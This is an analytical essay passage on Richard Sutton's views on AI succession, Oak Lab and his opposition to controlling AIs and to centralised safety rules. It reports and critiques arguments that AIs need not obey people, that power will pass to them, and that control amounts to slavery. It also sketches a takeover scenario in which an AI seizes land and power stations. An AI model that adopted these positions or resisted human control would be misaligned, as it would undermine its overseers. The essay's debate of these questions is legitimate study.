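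BetaKit reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found a company, Oak Lab, to pursue these ideas. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The company ultimately aims to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a dim light bulb. Javed conceded to Sequoia that today's memory chips would probably need more than that just to store the weights. Sutton joked that the large laboratories burn energy to "show they're real men". He therefore dislikes the race to build data centres because it is wasteful, while Barto dislikes it because of its motive.

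Sutton was raising money for Oak Lab when he spoke in Shanghai, so he now has a financial interest in language models falling short. But he did not adopt his opinion of them for the company's sake, since he had already written that the AI industry "has lost its way" in a summary of a talk published as Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025).

Sutton also argued in June 2026 that generative AI, which learns to produce outputs resembling its examples, cannot make real scientific discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own results. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* explains that good output usually owes its quality to the source material, and that nothing in that material shows whether truly new output is good. His claim would be weaker if a language model supplied the main ideas for solving a mathematical problem that had been open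 for decades.

Sutton could reply that people had to check the ideas, or that a model also trained with reinforcement learning is not purely generative. The second reply would keep his claim true, but the claim would then not apply to the leading models, which companies also train with reinforcement learning. His argument that mathematics is a special case is stronger. He told Sequoia that AI can already plan in games and proofs because the rules are known in advance, but that it has yet to learn for itself how an unfamiliar world works and then plan with that knowledge. Success in mathematics does not show whether language models can do this.

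OaK, the architecture Sutton proposes instead, would raise the problems that Barto describes. An OaK agent invents its own intermediate problems and learns skills for solving them. According to 胡's report, Sutton wants to leave the choice of those problems entirely to the agent. That would give it many more ways to do something its designers did not expect. Continual learning also makes testing harder, because the agent may soon differ from the version that passed its tests, while a language model with fixed weights stays the same.

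Sutton recognises part of this difficulty. He told Sequoia that people keep a language model's knowledge correct by checking it and then freezing it. His greatest ambition, he said, is a mind that can keep itself coherent without "drifting off into crazy land", though he was talking about the mind's knowledge, not its goals. When an interviewer asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded, he answered, "I don't think that's true at all," and said that the world would become more interesting for them.

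## Sutton's case for AI succession and against centralised control

Sutton has been less reassuring about humanity's future in his talks on AI succession, the passing of the leading role on Earth from humans to AI or AI-enhanced people. He gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 7 July 2023. That year Turing Post quoted him as saying that enhanced humans and then AIs would be humanity's successors, and that this "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

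Sutton's case for succession combines a prediction that it will happen with a judgement that people should welcome it. The two need separate support, because an inevitable outcome can still be bad. Death is inevitable, for example, but few people think that makes it good.

Sutton had held both views for years. In January 2015 he spoke at a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The last topic on his slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, was "the hard problem: Sharing power". He told the audience, which included people trying to keep AI under control, that many of them were "trying to make slavery work". He wrote that AIs would not all obey people and that "conventional humans will be less important". He advised his listeners to lose their sense of entitlement and include AIs in their "circle of empathy".

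### The prediction

Sutton laid out his reasoning most fully in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
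4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton called these "clear and sure to happen". Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, and challenged him only on how people should feel about it.

Sutton was less certain in 2015, when he asked on his slides whether human-level AI would inevitably arrive and answered "Very probably, say 90%", allowing for the chance that humanity would destroy itself first. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, the same odds he gave BetaKit ten years later. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, he put the chance of a deep understanding of intelligence at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, according to 金 (2026), in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*. His estimate for 2040 has therefore stayed the same through eleven years of progress in AI. His forecasts cover only when people will understand or build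 intelligence, and he gives no odds for the last step, in which power passes to it.

The absence of a world government makes AI hard to stop. In his slides, Sutton mentions strong economic incentives and "too many independent actors" for anyone to forbid it successfully. But people who disagree about how to run the world can still agree to ban a particular thing. Sutton seems to have thought so in 2017, when he and his co-authors asked Canada to work for an international agreement against autonomous weapons. He could reply that a ban on superintelligence would be harder to keep, because superintelligence is worth far more to its owners than such weapons are. That is a good reason to expect a ban to fail, but it doesn't show that a ban must fail.

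Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that US states have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress does not act on AI. A state can change how companies treat its residents, but it could not stop a laboratory in another country from building superintelligence. State laws might therefore make succession safer or slower without disproving Sutton's prediction.

The step from intelligence to power is weaker, as a conversation at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute two weeks before the keynote helps show. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, agreed with much of what Sutton said but criticised the habit of equating intelligence with dominance. Agüera y Arcas said that people who fear smarter beings will exterminate less smart ones forget that there are "virtually zero instances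 of that in the historical record". Sutton agreed, and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance.

Sutton cannot rely much on this point without weakening his own prediction, because if intelligence does not bring dominance, very intelligent machines may not end up in charge. He might answer that gaining power differs from dominating, as grown children often become more powerful than their parents without mistreating them. But that depends on what the children are like, which his four steps do not settle.

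Agüera y Arcas's claim about history is also too strong. Humans drove the dodo and many other animals to extinction, usually without meaning to, by hunting them or taking over their habitats. And among humans, power does not reliably go to the most intelligent. Sutton told Patel that most people have no say over atom bombs or nation states. Those who do are not obviously the most intelligent.

### Why he welcomes it

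Sutton welcomes succession mainly because he sees AIs as humanity's offspring. He told Patel that people can choose to regard them as children and celebrate their achievements, or to say "they're not us" and be horrified. He found it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. He also sees building AI as a continuation of people's efforts, over thousands of years, to understand themselves and think better.

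Sutton also sees succession as a great event in the history of the universe, following the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. He calls living things replicators, meaning that they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. AIs are designed, so their designers can change them deliberately and much faster than evolution could. He expects that AIs will eventually design other AIs, and he thinks people should be proud to bring about this move from replicated to designed beings.

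But on the 2015 slides Sutton recommended building AIs by "meta-design", in which people design only general principles and learning algorithms, and let data and computation determine the rest. The designers would understand how such a mind learns but, much like parents, might not understand what it had learned or come to want.

Sutton also has a moral objection to keeping AIs under control. On the slides, he defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He wrote that slavery is wrong and also makes enemies, so "super-intelligent slaves" would become "super-intelligent adversaries". In Toronto he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to choose an AI's goals. He thought that some AIs could be treated more like citizens than tools, but not others, such as self-driving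 vehicles.

By Sutton's own account, today's chatbots should be exceptions too. He says that language models have no goals, and a system without goals has no will to override, so testing or restricting ChatGPT does not enslave anyone. His moral objection concerns machines that do not exist yet, and companies cannot use it to excuse releasing today's products carelessly.

### Patel's challenges

Patel doubted that kinship should comfort anyone. The Nazis were human, he said, but people would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He also worried about how fast AI could gain power when people do not fully understand it.

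Sutton replied that most people have little influence over what happens anyway. He also thought attitudes to succession depend on how people feel about change. He considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", so he is open to change, while someone who likes things as they are will be more suspicious. Patel answered with the example of the Russian Revolution, saying that a Russian who was sick of the tsar in the 1900s would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it.

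Patel made the stronger argument in this exchange. A person with no control over nuclear weapons still has good reason to care who controls them, and being unhappy with the present does not make every alternative an improvement.

Sutton then granted that people "should try to make [the future] good", but warned them against feeling entitled to run it because they were here first. He thought they should work on their own lives and families, and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one way, since people who want different futures will come into conflict. The same objection applies to anyone who builds superintelligence, because a laboratory that succeeded would change the future of billions of people who had no part in the decision.

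Patel suggested treating AI as good parents treat their children, trying to pass on sound values without planning their whole careers. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel did not think so, but said that parents can still teach honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton agreed with teaching general principles that make a good future more likely, but added that children will still come up with values that seem strange to their parents. He also proposed the principle that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

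That is his most important concession, and it is hard to reconcile with his prediction. Someone can decline to have a computer implanted in their brain, but if AIs and enhanced people are certain to gain most of the power, everyone will have to live in a world run by them. Succession could therefore be imposed on people who don't choose to join it.

### Offspring with different values

The comparison with children also assumes that an AI will respond to its upbringing as a child does. Steven Byrnes, who criticised the approach to rewards in Silver and Sutton's essay on learning from experience, doubts this. In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he predicts that an agent trained in the way they describe would be "sociopathic", whether it thinks explicitly about its reward or simply regards ruthless behaviour as proper. He argues that today's language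 models get most of their behavioural tendencies from learning to predict human text and only a few from reinforcement learning, while such an agent would get nearly all of them from reinforcement learning.

The idea of AI as humanity's child fits language models better than the agents Sutton prefers, which is a problem for his argument. A language model learns from what people have written and picks up some of their manners and morals, but Sutton does not think it has much of a mind. The agent he prefers would learn from its own experience and inherit far less from people. Human children also usually have some natural sympathy for their parents, whereas somebody would have to work out how to give a machine that sympathy.

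In a lecture in Singapore on 6 June 2025, Sutton answered that people should change the AI's surroundings and not the AI itself, according to NUS News. He explained that people brought up where cooperation is not rational will not cooperate, and he wants AIs to find cooperation the natural thing to do. This is a sensible aim that does not require the AI to be kind, but cooperating with people must remain in the AI's interest.

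That may fail if the two sides are very unequal. Suppose that trade with people is worth 10 units a year to an AI, but that it could earn 100 a year by seizing their land and power stations, at a one-off cost of 50. The extra 90 a year would cover that cost in about seven months. To make cooperation the better choice, people would have to offer something the AI could not take, or keep enough power to deter a seizure. Sutton partly recognised this in the 2015 slides, where he wrote that people need "mechanisms (social, legal, political, cultural)" to make sure that sharing power works out well. He did not say what these would be, or how they would bind a party much stronger than the people who set them up.

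Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on keeping AI under human control, rejects the idea of sharing power in this way. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* he calls human control essential and disagrees with people who argue that the planet would be better off with intelligent machines and no humans. He does not name Sutton, who does not fit that description because he wants people and AIs to live together. But the two disagree about control, which Sutton thinks people will lose whether or not they try to keep it.

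### Against centralised control

Sutton argues that the politics of AI resembles the politics of people, and that in both, frightened people ask for too much control. He made this argument in Edmonton on 22 May 2025, at the annual conference of his institute, Amii. Hemmadi (2025), in *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, reports that he cited calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as examples of centralised control. He said fear was behind all of them, and likened them to restrictions on speech and to tariffs. He preferred "decentralized co-operation", in which researchers each pursue their own goals for AI.

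The comparison fits some of these measures better than others. A limit on computing power restricts what anyone may try to build, much as censorship restricts what anyone may say. A requirement to test products before selling them is more like a building code, which lets architects design what they like as long as the building is safe.

In Singapore two weeks later, Sutton said he feared that central authorities might take too much power and become authoritarian, or slow everything down with "sclerotic friction". He called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world" and thought central control would stifle it. When the moderator raised the view that safety requires developers to work behind closed doors, Sutton acknowledged "countervailing intuitions" but said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control".

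By September he was questioning the motives of the people who spread fear of AI. He told a conference in Shanghai that certain organisations and people benefit from the fear and have "stoked" it, according to China Daily's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The newspaper does not report whom he meant. Some companies may well gain from rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. But Barto, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, had been retired for more than a decade and had no obvious way to profit from the fear. If a person's interests were enough to discredit a view, they would count against Sutton too, since he has now founded an AI company.

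In Shanghai, Sutton also offered decentralised cooperation as an alternative to a common purpose. He argued that people with different aims can still live and trade together without anyone deciding for everyone. Sutton (2026) kept to this position in the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 10 February 2026. He opposed "centralized control based on fear/safety" and called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

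However, some of Sutton's own remarks to Patel suggest that AI itself might concentrate power. He imagined a digital mind that sends out copies of itself to learn about different subjects and then absorbs what they have learned, which he said would be extremely powerful. He expected the main obstacle to be corruption, because the returning knowledge could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that take over the mind that absorbs it. An AI that solved this problem could become a central authority more powerful than any government Sutton fears. He was describing a danger to the AI, but if the problem went unsolved, people might also have to live with powerful minds whose goals had been corrupted.

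### The calls to slow down in 2026

Calls for restraint grew in 2026. Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* that several leading AI executives agreed in September that the industry needed a coordinated slowdown, with international collaboration. Others resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supported the slowdown and in November proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

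Sutton does not appear to have commented publicly on these proposals. In Shanghai that July, he had said that some people have reasons to exaggerate how fast AI is progressing, and had called today's systems weak and unreliable but very useful, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. He would probably oppose the mandatory testing in Amodei's plan, because it is the sort of safety requirement he objected to in Edmonton. His view of a slowdown that companies agreed among themselves is harder to guess, because that could count as the voluntary cooperation he favours.

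People who want a slowdown disagree about how far it should go. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing. So even a supporter of a pause accepts that it might not last without an agreement between rivals, which supports Sutton's view that AI is hard to stop. But Lifland concludes that governments should try to reach that agreement, whereas Sutton tells people to prepare for succession.

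Barto does not appear to have commented publicly on AI succession or on whether governments should regulate AI. His only known statement on extinction is the one he signed in 2023, which proposed no policy. His comparison with bridges does not show whether he supports regulation, because he spoke only of good engineering practice, and both law and professional custom govern how engineers build bridges.

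### Safeguards without mandates

Sutton opposes imposed safety requirements, while Barto has taken no position on them. In their textbook, however, the two wrote that developers have an obligation to follow the best practices of similar technologies. heise online also credited both men with the complaint that companies do not test enough, though there is little evidence that Sutton shared it. These statements raise the question of whether Sutton can want safeguards before release and still oppose rules that require them.

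The duty described in the textbook need not be a legal one. Developers could agree on tests through a professional body, publish the results and refuse to release a system that failed. Customers could refuse to buy untested systems. A company could adopt Seldonian algorithms now, without waiting for a government. Such standards would meet the duty and fit Sutton's wish for cooperation among independent groups.

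A law that barred companies from releasing untested systems would meet the same duty, but Sutton would probably see it as centralised control. He might object less to other laws, such as one that let injured customers sue a careless company, because no central office would have to approve each product in advance. His 2015 slides included legal mechanisms among the things people would need to live with AI, so he has not always regarded law as a threat. He has not made clear which kinds of law he would accept now.

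Sutton thinks nobody can hold back AI because there are too many independent actors and too much money at stake. The same conditions weaken voluntary standards, because they make it hard for companies to keep a promise to test. A company that spends six months checking a product may lose its customers to one that spends none, and the temptation to skip the checks grows with the product's value.
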